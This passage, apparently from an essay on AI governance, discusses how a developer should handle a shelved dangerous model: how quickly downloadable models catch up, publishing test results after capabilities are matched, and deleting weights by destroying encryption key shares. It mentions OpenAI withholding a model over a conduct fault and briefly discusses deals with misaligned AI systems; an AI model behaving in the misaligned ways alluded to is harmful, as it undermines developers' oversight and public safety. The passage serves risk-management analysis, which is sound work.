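Part of a shelved model's danger disappears once anyone can download an equally capable model, even if the shelved model's developer does nothing. A thief then gains little by stealing the shelved model, and keeping its abilities secret protects much less. Releasing a model adds danger only if people can do more harm with it than with models they already have.

How soon downloadable models match the shelved model depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. Suppose the lag is three months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking, and the shelved model is four months ahead of anything on sale. If these gaps stay the same, downloadable models would match its general ability after about seven months and its hacking ability after ten or eleven.

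An average lag can mislead, because a shelved model could stay ahead for years in one dangerous subject, especially if other developers deliberately leave that subject out of their training. The developer should therefore compare the models on the ability that worried it, and elicit that ability equally thoroughly from each. It should also compare its model only with those that people can already download, because if companies could cite the releases they expect from rivals, each could use the others as an excuse.

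Catching up does not fix a fault in a model's conduct, so the argument gives OpenAI almost no reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Time also removes much of the commercial reason to bring a model back. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only about seven weeks after confirming that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

A developer can stop keeping a shelved model secret without releasing its weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft, but argues that the public has a right to know about the risks developers take. Once others have matched the model's abilities, the developer could publish its test results and describe the faults it found, leaving out hazardous details.

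### Deleting the weights

Shelving a model ends the risks of using it, but METR points out that the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist. A developer has to weigh that risk against the model's value for research and later investigations.

Storing a model costs little. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's commitments, reports that three AI models each estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. For a dangerous model, the main expenses are the security staff, the isolated machines and the annual review.

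The case for deleting a shelved model is usually strongest at the start. Suppose the chance of theft is 0.5% a year and downloadable models match the shelved one after a year. Over ten years, the total chance of theft is about 5%, but only a theft in the first year would give the thief much that was new. A developer that waits several years before deleting the model has already taken most of the risk, and it also loses the evidence. But if the model has an ability that public models still lack, every further year of keeping it adds danger.

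A promise to preserve weights complicates the decision. *Model weight preservation* finds Haggstrom's objection to keeping very dangerous models fairly compelling. It also questions whether preservation would benefit a model even if models have interests, and compares preservation to keeping a dead person's DNA. One reply to Haggstrom is that an unbreakable promise might help people make deals with misaligned AI systems, but the essay doubts that anyone would believe such a promise and thinks one with stated safety exceptions would be more credible. A developer should therefore publish its exceptions before it needs them, so that a later deletion does not look like a broken promise.

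Deletion is easiest to justify when a model has a dangerous ability that no public model can match and the developer can't promptly fix a known security weakness. If there is time, staff should first collect more answers and recordings of internal activity, and check that no investigation or court case needs the model. They can keep the rest of the baseline under its existing controls.

The quickest way to delete several encrypted copies is to destroy the key. If reconstructing the key takes two of three custodians' shares, destroying any two makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any on a lost backup disk. This assumes that nobody has kept a copy of the key or of a destroyed share, and it does not affect unencrypted copies. Nobody can prove that none of these copies survives, so the evidence for deletion consists of the access logs and the search for copies carried out before shelving.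 If the developer still has the training data and the recipe, it could train a similar model again, so it should protect those too if it deleted the weights because the model was dangerous.
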